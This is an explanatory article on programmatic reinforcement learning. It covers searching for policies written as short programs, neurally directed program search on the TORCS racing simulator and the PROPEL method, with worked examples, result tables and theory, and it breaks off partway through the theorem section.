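# Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning: searching for policies written as programs, with a neural network as guide

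## What is a programmatic policy, and why is it hard to find a good one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a piece of decision-making software, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The rule that picks the agent's actions is its policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose many numerical weights are set by training and mean nothing to a person who reads them. A programmatic policy is a short computer program that does the same job, taking in observations and returning an action. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) defined the problem as finding the program in a fixed, small programming language that earns the most reward, and a lot of later work adopted this definition. Finding that program is hard, for reasons that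 a very simple game can show.

### States, actions and rewards

The game is CartPole, a standard first exercise included in Gymnasium, a software library of test environments. A pole stands on a cart that moves along a frictionless track, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right (Gymnasium, *Cart Pole*). At each step the agent observes the situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes this loop as the basis of everything from chess to robot control.

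The state is the complete situation at one moment. In CartPole, it consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. The CartPole agent observes all four numbers, but a robot may sense only the walls next to it, and this makes the problem partially observable. The reward is a number that scores each step. Gymnasium gives +1 for every step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart leaves the track, or the episode reaches its limit of 500 steps.

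The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so in CartPole it equals the number of steps survived. Many definitions also discount future rewards. Verma and colleagues multiply the reward at step i by γ^i, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy, written π, maps what the agent has observed to an action, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which return one action for each state, from stochastic policies, which return probabilities over actions. Some policies use only the latest observation, while others use the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far.

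A modest neural policy for CartPole might have four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs. That makes 4,610 weights, all of which can affect the choice between left and right. Here is a program for the same task, with `spin` standing for the pole's angular velocity:

```
def policy(position, velocity, angle, spin):
    if angle + spin > 0:
        return PUSH_RIGHT
    else:
        return PUSH_LEFT
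```

If the pole is leaning or toppling to the right, the cart moves right to get back under it. It is also easy to see a flaw in the program, because `position` never appears after the first line, so nothing stops the cart from drifting off the end of the track. A neural network could have the same flaw, but you couldn't see it by reading the weights.

### Grammars and syntax trees

To search for programs, a computer needs an exact definition of what counts as one. Solar-Lezama (2018), in the MIT course notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, defines a program as a description of how to perform a computation, written in some notation. That notation can be limited. Arithmetic, for example, is enough to work out a restaurant tip but not to find the smallest number in a list. A domain-specific language (DSL) is limited on purpose, and Solar-Lezama advises giving it "enough expressiveness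 to solve our problem, but not much more."

A grammar lists the rules for building programs in the language. Solar-Lezama's grammar for arithmetic has three:

```
expr ::= N | expr + expr | expr * expr
```

An expression is a number, or two expressions joined by a plus sign or a times sign. Applying these rules produces an abstract syntax tree, which removes any need for brackets. The tree for 5 + (3 * 2), which equals 11, has a plus at the root, with 5 on one branch and a times node holding 3 and 2 on the other. The tree for (5 + 3) * 2, which equals 16, has the times at the root.

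Policy languages work in the same way. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) uses a language for Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. The language has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker), five perceptions such as `frontIsClear` and `markersPresent`, and the usual `if`, `while` and `repeat`. It has no variables or subroutines. If markers are present, one small Karel program makes the robot pick one up and then move. The program's tree has the `if` near the top, with the condition on one branch and the two actions on the other. Even without variables, a Karel program has a simple kind of memory, because execution pauses after each action and resumes from the same line, so identical observations can lead to different actions.

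### Trying every program

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs that meet some requirement. The most direct method is enumeration, which generates programs one after another and tests each. Top-down enumeration starts with the outer structure and fills in the gaps. Bottom-up enumeration starts with the smallest pieces, such as `angle` and `spin`, and combines them into larger ones. The next lecture in Solar-Lezama's course, *Bottom Up Explicit Search*, notes that the bottom-up order has the advantage of reaching small programs first, so it returns the smallest one that works.

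The trouble is the number of candidates. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, illustrate it with a grammar of two rules:

```
E ::= x | f(E, E)
```

Even in a language with one variable, x, and one two-argument function, f, the number of expressions grows quickly with depth. Let N(d) be the number of expressions of depth at most d. Each one is either x alone or an f with two arguments of depth at most d − 1, and any first argument can go with any second, so N(d) = 1 + N(d − 1)². The counts for depths 0 to 5 are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330, and the count for depth 6 is about 210 billion. Gumin and colleagues' enumerator tested about two million policies per game in twenty minutes on a laptop. At that rate, testing every expression of depth at most 6 would take about four years.

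Synthesizers shrink the search space by discarding duplicates. When the requirement is a fixed list of inputs and desired outputs, two expressions that agree on every listed input are interchangeable, so the synthesizer can discard one of them and everything it would have built from it. Gumin and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for policies, because a policy's inputs are the situations its own actions bring about, so no fixed list exists. They ban redundant forms of expression instead. In the toy grammar, forbidding an f in the second argument of another f cuts the growth from doubly exponential to linear, but it also excludes most of the language.

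Numeric constants make the search harder. The condition `angle + spin > 0` is a special case of `angle + c1 * spin > c2`, and if each constant can take a thousand values, that one line covers a million programs. *Bottom Up Explicit Search* reports that enumeration does very poorly at discovering constants. Many methods therefore choose the program's architecture (its branches, loops and calls) first, then use a numerical optimizer to set the constants. Verma and colleagues call a program whose constants are not yet set a template. They list short templates first and fit the constants of each with Bayesian optimization, a technique for tuning a few numbers when each trial takes a lot of time or computation.

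### Climbing without a slope

Local search starts from one program and keeps improving it, instead of listing every program. At each step it looks in the current program's neighbourhood, which is the set of programs that one permitted edit can reach. Carvalho and colleagues edit a program's syntax tree by picking a node at random, removing one of its branches, and generating a random replacement from the rules of the grammar. Hill climbing generates a number of these neighbours, runs each in the environment, moves to one with a higher return, and repeats. When no neighbour scores higher, the search has reached a local maximum and stops. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (Moraes and Lelis, 2024) describes a version that then restarts from a new random program, and keeps doing so until the computing budget runs out.

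The method depends on better programs lying next to good ones. The CartPole program shows how easily that fails.

| Condition in the second line | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `angle + spin > 0` | pushes the cart under the falling pole | the pole stays up |
| `angle + spin < 0` | pushes the cart out from under the pole | the pole falls in about ten steps |
| `angle + angle > 0` | reacts to the lean and ignores the speed | each swing is wider than the last, and the pole falls |
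| `spin + angle > 0` | the same as the first | the same score |

Changing one symbol in a program can turn a good policy into a useless one. Changing a neural network's weight by a thousandth shifts the return slightly, and the direction of that shift shows which way to adjust the weight next, but there is no intermediate step between `>` and `<` in a program. Verma and colleagues warn that return as a function of the program "can vary irregularly", and give this as their reason for not searching on return directly.

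The last row of the table describes a less obvious problem. Moraes and Lelis observe that small edits often don't change a program's behaviour. For example, inserting `if False then c` has no effect, whatever c is. The search still has to do a full run of the edited program in the environment, but the run provides no new information. If every neighbour it samples behaves identically, the search stops, even when a much better program is close by. Some tasks provide no signal at all at the start. Gumin and colleagues compare many of their games to a needle in a haystack, because a whole population of random programs may score zero.

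Local search can still work. Moraes and Lelis also note that neighbouring programs share most of their code, which can produce a chain of steadily improving programs, and Carvalho and colleagues got strong results on Karel with plain hill climbing. How uneven the search space is depends on the task and the language.

### Copying an expert, and drifting away from it

Another way to deal with the missing slope is imitation learning, which scores a program by how closely its actions match those of an expert that already plays well, rather than by its return. The expert can be a person, a planning algorithm or a trained network. This score is far more informative than return. The third program in the table fails at the game, but it agrees with the first whenever lean and spin point the same way, and a search can build on that partial agreement. Neurally directed program search, the method of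 Verma and colleagues, uses a trained network as the expert.

Fitting a policy to a recording of the expert is the obvious procedure, and it can fail because the policy's own mistakes lead it into situations the expert never entered, where the recording offers no guidance. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how these mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and an episode lasts T steps. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the policy would make about Tε of them per episode. Because every action after the first mistake may also be wrong, the expected number can grow as T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a 500-step episode, that is 250 mistakes instead of 0.5. The bound describes the worst case,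 but some problems do behave this badly.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the expert act, record the situations and the expert's actions, and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.
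5. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Plain copying did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from an error. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off completely after 15 rounds of about a thousand data points each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained on recordings would end up pressed against the obstacle without having learned how to get free. With DAgger, the learner got stuck this way during training, and the expert's response was added to its data.

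The theory guarantees that total error grows in proportion to T if the expert can recover easily from the learner's mistakes and some policy in the permitted set closely matches the expert. A small policy language may contain no program that matches the expert closely enough. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex over the set of policies, roughly like a single smooth bowl, and this does not hold for a set of discrete programs. Program search can therefore use DAgger's procedure, but without its guarantee.

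### A controller in one line

Left or right is a crude choice. Steering a car takes a continuous value, and for this Verma and colleagues built their programs from PID controllers, a standard device of control engineering. A PID controller has a target and adds up three terms: one proportional to the current error, one to the accumulated error (the integral), and one to the change in the error since the last reading (the derivative). Their search found the following steering rule for a simulated race car, where the target is the centre of the track, at position 0:

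```
steer = 0.97 * (0 - now) + 0.05 * (sum of the last five errors) + 49.98 * (previous - now)
```

If a car's last five positions were 0.108, 0.106, 0.104, 0.102 and 0.100, the rule gives −0.097 − 0.026 + 0.100 = −0.023. The first two terms turn the car back toward the centre. The third nearly cancels them, because the car is already moving that way and a harder turn would make it overshoot. The form of the rule was known in advance, and the search had to find the three multipliers. Verma and colleagues encoded such knowledge in a sketch, a restricted grammar that in this case allowed only PID controllers and `if` statements to switch between them.

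### What programs are supposed to offer

Researchers accept the difficulty of the search because they expect programs to be readable, checkable and transferable. Verma's doctoral thesis, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), includes an acceleration policy that amounts to one sentence: if the car is close to the centre line, aim for a higher engine speed, otherwise for a lower one. That is certainly easier to follow than a neural network. However, Verma and colleagues called their programs human-readable "by construction" and wrote that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability, so the claim is based on how the code looks. Saulières's survey also sorts policies into interpretable kinds by their form. Its tables list only eight works whose policies are programs, compared with 27 that use decision trees.

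The claim that programmatic policies can be checked is better supported, because software for proving properties of programs has existed for decades. For instance, Verma and colleagues proved that one policy's acceleration command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03 when sensor readings are within their normal ranges. They added that this bound is of little use in their simulator, which clips commands to a fixed range anyway. A proof is useful only if someone has thought of a property that matters.

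Programmatic policies are claimed to transfer to similar tasks because a small language leaves little room to memorize the details of the training task. Verma and colleagues reported such transfer between race tracks. But their language included PID controllers, which already contained a good deal of knowledge about how to drive. Comparing their programs with a network that lacked this knowledge cannot show how much of the benefit came from writing the policy as a program and how much came from the knowledge built into the language.

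## How does neurally directed program search turn a network into a program?

Neurally directed program search (NDPS) produces a program a few lines long from a trained neural network. Verma and colleagues published it in 2018 together with a framework, programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL), which defines the problem the search has to solve. They tested NDPS mainly on The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), an open-source game with detailed physics.

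### The problem and the language

Anyone posing a PIRL problem supplies an environment and a sketch S. The answer is the program e* that earns the most among all those the sketch permits:

```
e*   = argmax R(e)   over all programs e that S permits
```

Here R(e) is the program's expected discounted return. The program that maximizes it depends on both the sketch and the environment. A looser sketch may permit a better program, but it also permits far more bad ones, which makes the search harder.

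Slightly simplified, the grammar of the full policy language fits on one line:

```
E ::= c | x | op(E, ..., E) | peek(x, i) | fold(f, x)
```

An expression is a constant, a variable, a basic operation on other expressions, or one of two functions that use past sensor readings, `peek` and `fold`. A program receives the whole history of every sensor. `peek(x, -1)` returns the latest reading of sensor x, and `peek(x, -2)` returns the one before it. `fold` combines a list of readings one at a time, so `fold(+, x)` adds them up. Because histories grow during an episode, Verma and colleagues limit `fold` to a fixed number of recent readings, five in the racing experiments. These two functions let a program react to trends without storing anything in variables.

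The policy language is meant to express each computation compactly and in few ways, because every extra way to write the same program is one more candidate to test. A type system also rejects expressions that make no sense, such as a request for the eleventh reading in a history of ten.

### The driving task and its sketch

TORCS offers a controller up to 89 sensor readings and five controls, including the clutch and the gears. Verma and colleagues used its practice mode, which has no race strategy such as pit stops, and kept 29 sensors and two actions, acceleration and steering. They don't list the sensors, but *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras* (yanpanlau, 2016), a public recipe for training a network on TORCS, also uses 29 inputs: 19 range-finder readings of the distance to the edge of the track, three readings of the car's speed, four of its wheels' speed, and one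 each for engine speed, the car's angle to the track and its distance from the centre line.

In Verma's thesis, the reward at each step is the car's speed along the track, minus its speed across the track, minus its speed times its distance from the centre line. That distance is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges, according to the competition manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013). A car heading straight down the track at a speed of 100 therefore earns 100 per step on the centre line and 50 halfway to the edge.

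The sketch for this task, which permits only PID controllers and ways of switching between them, consists of six rules:

```
P ::= peek(ε - h, -1)
I ::= fold(+, ε - h)
D ::= peek(h, -2) - peek(h, -1)
C ::= c1 * P + c2 * I + c3 * D
B ::= c0 + c1 * peek(h1, -1) + ... + cm * peek(hm, -1) > 0  |  B and B  |  B or B
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
```

h is the history of one sensor, and ε is the target for its reading. P, I and D are the proportional, integral and derivative terms, and C is a controller that weights all three. B is a condition on the current sensor readings. A program E is either a controller or an `if` statement that chooses between two smaller programs. The search chooses which sensor each controller reads, how strongly it weights each term, how many controllers there are (the experiments allowed up to five nested `if` statements), and when to switch between them. The rest of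 the program's form is fixed in advance.

### From network to program, step by step

1. Train the oracle. For TORCS this is a network trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions such as steering. One network chooses the actions while a second learns to predict the return, and the second network's gradient shows how to improve the first.
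2. Record the oracle. Let it drive one lap, and store the sensor readings and the oracle's action at every step. Call this collection H.
3. Choose a starting program. Generate a pool of templates from the sketch, fit the constants of each one so that it imitates the oracle on H, and list the best imitators. Race them, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
4. Augment the inputs. Race the current program for a lap, query the oracle for the action it would have taken in each situation, and add the answers to H.
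5. List the neighbours. Replace the program's constants with blanks, delete some of its subexpressions, and regrow them from the rules of the sketch, shortest first.
6. Fit the constants of each neighbour, and move to the neighbour whose actions are closest to the oracle's across all of H.
7. Race the new program for a lap. If it earned more than the last one, return to step 4. Otherwise stop, and return the last one.

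Step 6 measures closeness by adding up the differences between the two policies' actions:

```
d(oracle, e) = Σ ‖ e(h) − oracle(h) ‖   over all histories h in H
```

Suppose the oracle steers 0.10, −0.05 and 0.00 at three recorded moments, and the program steers 0.08, −0.01 and 0.00. The distance is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.06. NDPS searches for constants that make this distance small using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results for the constants tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones to try.

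Verma and colleagues found NDPS "quite sensitive" to the starting program, which is why step 3 tests a shortlist instead of simply taking the best imitator. According to the thesis, the method builds the pool by generating random sentences from the sketch's grammar and filling each sensor slot with a randomly chosen sensor, favouring templates with few constants.

Step 4, input augmentation, follows the DAgger procedure of Ross and colleagues. Verma and colleagues give the example of a candidate program that steers into a wall, which the oracle never does.

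DAgger tries to match the expert, whereas NDPS uses the expert to decide where to search and the return to decide which programs to keep. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes the local search as optimizing a mixture of agreement and return. But in the published pseudocode, distance alone picks the next program, while return picks the starting point and determines when the search ends. The search stops after the first round without improvement, even if the next round would have produced a much better program.

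### Why imitation is the easier target

TORCS updates the race every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, so a driver who acts on every update makes about 2,700 decisions in a 54-second lap. The return is a single score for all of them. A program that could handle the whole track except the first bend, where it crashes, scores about as badly as one that can't drive at all, and it's impossible to tell from the score which decision was at fault.

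Distance from the oracle is measured separately for each of the 2,700 decisions. The program that steers badly at one bend would still score well on most of the lap, and fixing its steering there would immediately lower the distance. Distance also takes little computation, because once H exists, NDPS can test thousands of settings of the constants against the stored readings without driving again.

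Distance from the oracle is only a proxy for good driving. The sum gives a small error on a straight the same weight as an equally small error at the entrance to a hairpin, where it may end the race. It also penalizes every departure from the oracle, including any that would improve the driving. The races in steps 3 and 7 guard against the first problem, because a program that imitates the oracle closely but crashes earns little reward. They help less with the second, because the search only proposes programs that resemble the oracle.

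### Working an acceleration program by hand

NDPS found the following acceleration program by training on Aalborg, the harder of the two tracks in the experiment. The published version has two branches with identical multipliers, so it shortens to this:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

accelerate = 3.97  * (target - rpm_now)
           + 0.01  * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
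           + 48.79 * (rpm_previous - rpm_now)
```

`rpm` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 29 sensors, the program reads only `rpm` and the one for the car's position on the track. Suppose the car is on the centre line and the last five engine speed readings are all 0.42. In the right-hand column below, the last reading is 0.43 instead.

| Term | Engine speed steady at 0.42 | Last reading rises to 0.43 |
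|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3.97 × 0.02 = 0.0794 | 3.97 × 0.01 = 0.0397 |
| Integral | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010 | 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 |
| Derivative | 48.79 × 0 = 0 | 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.4879 |
| Output | 0.0804 | −0.4473 |

The gas pedal in TORCS runs from 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), according to Loiacono and colleagues. In the steady case, the program presses it about 8% of the way down. In the second case, the engine is still below its target, so the first two terms are positive, but the derivative term is negative and twelve times as large as both together. The output is therefore negative, and the simulator clips it to zero. A rise of only 0.0015 between two readings would be enough to cut the gas completely. So when the engine is near its target speed, the program mostly limits how fast that speed can climb. Verma and colleagues also used symbolic verification to prove that if the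 recent readings change by less than 0.006 in total, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49.

The condition in the first line holds only when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. A position of 0.001 is a thousandth of the way from the centre line to the edge, or five millimetres on a track ten metres wide. A car six millimetres off centre gets the lower target, and at a steady engine speed of 0.42 the program outputs −0.0804, so the car gets no gas.

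The program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, has the same form but sets higher engine-speed targets, 0.64 and 0.60. Its multipliers are 0.95, 5.02 and 43.89. If the engine stays a fixed amount below target, the proportional and integral terms together multiply that error by 0.95 + 5 × 5.02 = 26.05. In the Aalborg program, the combined multiplier is 3.97 + 5 × 0.01 = 4.02. Two programs with the same structure can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they respond to the same error.

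### The lap times

Verma and colleagues tested the full search method and versions with one component missing. They gave each version up to twelve hours to produce a program that could finish a race, then recorded the program's average lap time over three laps and its average reward per step.

| Agent | CG-Speedway-1: lap time | Reward | Aalborg: lap time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (the oracle) | 54.27 s | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
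| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
| NDPS without `if` statements | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| No oracle | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | timeout | – |
| No input augmentation | timeout | – | timeout | – |
| No sketch | timeout | – | timeout | – |

The program is 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. On the easier track, however, their rewards differ by less than 3%. The reward is speed minus penalties, so the penalties for moving sideways and straying from the centre line must have offset much of the network's speed advantage there.

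Without the oracle, the search found a program that could complete a lap of CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, though its lap took twice as long as the NDPS program's. The search found nothing for Aalborg in twelve hours. The version without augmentation finished neither track, even though it had the oracle's recorded lap to learn from. It did worse on CG-Speedway-1 than the version with no oracle, as one would expect from Ross and colleagues' analysis of accumulating mistakes. The version without a sketch had both the oracle and the augmentation, but it had to search the full policy language, where a random program has almost no chance of completing a lap.

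Removing the `if` statements made very little difference. On CG-Speedway-1 the program was 0.04 seconds slower, well within the one-second variation that Verma and colleagues attribute to different starting positions in the simulator. When two programs are within one second of each other, NDPS keeps the one with fewer `if` statements, so it should have chosen the branchless program on this track if the same search had found it. On Aalborg the branchless program was 6.26 seconds slower, or about 4%. Some of that gap may be due to better constants, since the two programs came from separate searches and the branch in the published acceleration program applies only within millimetres of the centre line. Most of what the program can do comes from ordinary PID control, which the sketch supplied. The search mainly picked the sensors and tuned the numbers.

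These results come from very few runs, with Rajabpour and colleagues putting the number at three models. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), which introduced PROPEL, a method that alternates between improving the network and the program, reports a larger test of NDPS, with 25 seeds (independent repetitions) on each of five tracks. On Aalborg, the median lap took 163 seconds for NDPS and 101 for the network, and each crashed in 40% of its runs. Their crash rates were identical on all five tracks, from 24% on the easiest to 92% on the hardest, so NDPS evidently can't repair a network that hasn't learned to drive.

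### Smoother steering

Verma and colleagues also compared how smoothly the two agents steer. They calculated the standard deviation of all the steering commands in a race and treated a lower value as a sign of smoother driving.

| Agent | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.5981 | 0.9008 |
| NDPS program | 0.1312 | 0.2483 |

Steering commands run from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left), so their standard deviation can't exceed 1. A driver would reach 1 only by steering at full lock the whole time, split equally between left and right. The network's standard deviation on Aalborg was 0.90, which implies that at least about three quarters of its commands were beyond half lock.

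Standard deviation measures how widely the commands spread, regardless of their order. A driver who held the wheel hard left for half the race and hard right for the other half would score 1 despite turning it only once. Better evidence comes from a plot of the commands along a stretch of CG-Speedway-1 and a video that shows the network steering erratically. Verma and colleagues credit the sketch for the difference. They also report that the programs finished laps on unfamiliar tracks and drove further than the network when sensors were blocked, though Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the completed laps to slower driving.

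### Three smaller tasks

An appendix reports tests of NDPS on three standard tasks from OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm until its tip passes a certain height. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to get out of a valley. Both tasks give a reward of −1 per step for up to 200 steps. The third task is an older version of CartPole that ends after 200 steps instead of 500.

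Because these tasks have only two or three possible actions, Verma and colleagues could also set the constants with an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. They wrote one condition for each recorded history, requiring the policy's output to match the oracle's within a fixed error, and had the solver satisfy as many conditions as possible.

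| | Acrobot | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −63.17 | 197.53 | −84.73 |
| NDPS with the solver | −84.16 | 183.15 | −108.06 |
| NDPS with Bayesian optimization | −127.21 | 143.21 | −143.86 |
| Score that counts as solved | none | 195 | −110 |

The solver did better on every task, by 40 points on CartPole, so the method for choosing constants can matter a lot even when the language is the same. The solver does not scale well to continuous actions, which is why the racing experiments used Bayesian optimization. Only the solver's program for MountainCar reached the official threshold.

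The published programs are tiny. The one for Acrobot reads a single sensor out of six. The one for CartPole compares the sum of the cart's last five positions with the pole's angular velocity, and never looks at the pole's angle. The one for MountainCar appears in the appendix as follows, with names in place of sensor and action numbers:

```
if 0.2498 - position > 0 and 0.0035 - velocity < 0:
    push left
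else:
    push right
```

The program can't be right as printed. Until the car is well up the right-hand slope, the program pushes left when the car is moving right at more than a crawl, and right when it is moving left. This works against the car's momentum and would leave it in the valley. Changing the `<` in the velocity condition to `>` makes the program push the way the car is already moving, which is the standard solution, so the sign is probably a misprint. A reader who knows the task can find this error in a minute or two, but could not find one wrong weight in a network that quickly.

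On a task this small, the oracle is no longer necessary. In *EliteTable*, Farmer (2026) had a large language model write Python policies, then revise and combine the best ones over ten generations, with no neural policy to imitate. Of the tasks in the paper, only MountainCar has the same settings as in 2018, and there the median score over ten searches was −107.07 on new episodes, almost the same as NDPS with the solver. Six of the ten final programs reached −110. Instead of an oracle, the language model had documentation of the task in its prompts. Its median score was still about 22 steps worse than that of the network Verma and colleagues used as their oracle.

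## Does it help to train the network and the program together?

NDPS trains its neural oracle first and then leaves it fixed. The program inherits the oracle's failures, as their identical crash rates showed. The oracle may also drive in ways that no program in the policy language can reproduce, and nothing in its training discourages this. In PROPEL, a 2019 method by Verma and colleagues, a network improves the current program, a search turns the result back into a program, and the next network starts from that new program. In their tests, PROPEL's programs drove faster than those from NDPS, but on the hardest tracks the method worked only when it started from a hand-written controller.

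### Two gaps between a network and its copy

The distillation gap is the performance lost when a program imitates a neural oracle. One of its causes is the representation gap, the part of the oracle's behaviour that no program in the language can express. The two are easy to confuse, but a toy problem shows how they differ.

Suppose a policy faces only two situations, and its one sensor reads 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The language permits only programs of the form `action = c * reading`, so a program outputs c in the first situation and 2c in the second. The ideal actions are 1 and 7, and errors in the first situation are six times as expensive:

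```
cost = 6 * (first action - 1)² + (second action - 7)²
```

| Policy | First action | Second action | Squared distance from the network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained network | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest program (c = 3) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Best program (c = 2) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

No value of c gives both 1 and 7, and that mismatch is the representation gap. A search for the closest program returns c = 3, so the distillation gap is 25. The language accounts for only 15 of those points, since even the best program has a gap of 15. The other 10 come from choosing the program that most resembles the network instead of the one that performs best. In practice a search may also miss the closest program, which widens the gap further.

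The same thing happens in larger tasks. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) had a simulated four-legged robot walk to a goal in a maze. With their neural oracle in control, the robot ended, on average, at 11% of its starting distance from the goal. It ended at 33% with a program trained to imitate the oracle, as in NDPS, and at 10% with a program trained on reward alone. A program could therefore do as well as the network, but imitating the network did not produce one that did.

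The performance-difference lemma of Kakade and Langford gives an exact formula for how disagreeing with the oracle changes the program's return. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which converts neural policies into threshold rules, builds its theory on this lemma. An action's advantage is the return it gains or loses compared with the policy's usual choice in the same situation. The program's return minus the oracle's equals the discounted sum of the advantages of the program's actions, calculated from the oracle's expected returns, over the situations the program visits. A disagreement can therefore greatly reduce the return only where the choice of action matters. Plain distance from the oracle omits this weighting by advantage, just as it omits the factor of six in the toy problem.

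*From Black Box to Executable Logic* also proves that threshold rules can imitate a network arbitrarily closely, and that the gap in return then closes, but the number of rules needed grows exponentially. Adding rules to close the representation gap would soon defeat the purpose of having a short program. PROPEL instead changes the network and keeps the language as it is.

### One round of PROPEL

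PROPEL adds the outputs of a program π and a network f to make a mixed policy h:

```
h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s)
```

Here s is the current state, and λ sets how much the network can contribute. If the program steers 0.20, the network outputs −0.50 and λ is 0.1, the mixed policy steers 0.15. A network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 could never change this program's steering by more than 0.1. The algorithm runs as follows:

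1. Start from a program π. If the starting point is a trained network, first turn it into a program, as in step 4.
2. Create a network f with random weights and add it to π.
3. Train f by policy gradient, a method that estimates from rollouts how each weight affects the return and adjusts the weights accordingly. The program π stays fixed.
4. Turn h back into a program by imitation, using the DAgger procedure with h as the expert and a program synthesizer as the learner.
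5. Make the result the new π, discard f, and return to step 2.

Each training update in step 3 has the form

```
f  ←  f − η λ ∇J(π + λ f)
```

where J is the expected discounted cost (lower is better, the reverse of return), ∇J is its slope, and η is the step size. In the racing experiments DDPG estimates the slope, as it does when training the oracle for NDPS. In step 4, Verma and colleagues also keep the situations from earlier rounds of PROPEL and relabel them with the current h's actions, which saves a lot of driving.

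NDPS amounts to a PROPEL run that starts from a network and stops after the first conversion to a program. PROPEL's extra rounds change the network that the synthesizer has to copy. Rajabpour and colleagues describe this network as one trained not to become "too different" from what a program can express. Its task is also easier, because it only has to correct a program that may already drive, whereas an NDPS oracle has to learn to drive from scratch.

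### A gradient step and a projection

The theory behind PROPEL begins with gradient descent, which lowers a loss by repeatedly taking a small step down its slope. When only some points are allowed, projected gradient descent takes the same step and then moves to the nearest allowed point. In the toy problem, the allowed points are the pairs (c, 2c), and a network can output any pair.

Start from the imitator, c = 3, which outputs (3, 6). The slope of the cost is 12 × (3 − 1) = 24 for the first action and 2 × (6 − 7) = −2 for the second. A step of size 0.1 gives

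```
(3, 6) − 0.1 * (24, −2) = (0.6, 6.2)
```

This point has a loss of 1.6, but no program outputs it. The nearest program has c = (0.6 + 2 × 6.2) / 5 = 2.6 and a loss of 18.6. The projection undoes most of the improvement, but this program is still better than the previous one, which had a loss of 25. The next two rounds give c = 2.36 and c = 2.216, and the sequence approaches the best program, c = 2.

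The size of each step matters because, if the network trained all the way to (1, 7) in every round, the nearest program would always be c = 3 and nothing would improve. In PROPEL, a small λ keeps the network's correction from going that far.

A real policy has an action for every possible state, so it is a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, one for each state. Verma and colleagues treat PROPEL as an approximate form of mirror descent in that space. Mirror descent generalizes projected gradient descent by letting the user choose how to measure distance. The user picks a smooth, bowl-shaped function R and derives a measure of distance from it, the Bregman divergence:

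```
D(u, v) = R(u) − R(v) − ⟨∇R(v), u − v⟩
```

The angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If R(u) is half the squared length of u, D is half the ordinary squared distance, and mirror descent becomes the procedure in the toy problem. Another choice of R gives a measure suited to probabilities. The experiments mainly used the ordinary squared distance.

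### What the theorem promises

The main theorem compares PROPEL's programs with the best program in the language, π*:

```
E[ (1/T) Σ J(π_t) ] − J(π*)  =  O( σ √(1/T + ε) + β )
```

The left-hand side is the expected regret: the average cost of the programs from all T rounds, minus the cost of π*. The right-hand side has four ingredients:

- T is the number of rounds.
- σ measures the noise in the estimated slopes. They come from a limited number of rollouts, so σ² is a bound on their variance.
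- β is a bound on the bias of those estimates, the error that would remain after averaging over many of them.
- ε is a bound on the projection error, the distance between the program that the synthesizer finds and the true nearest program.

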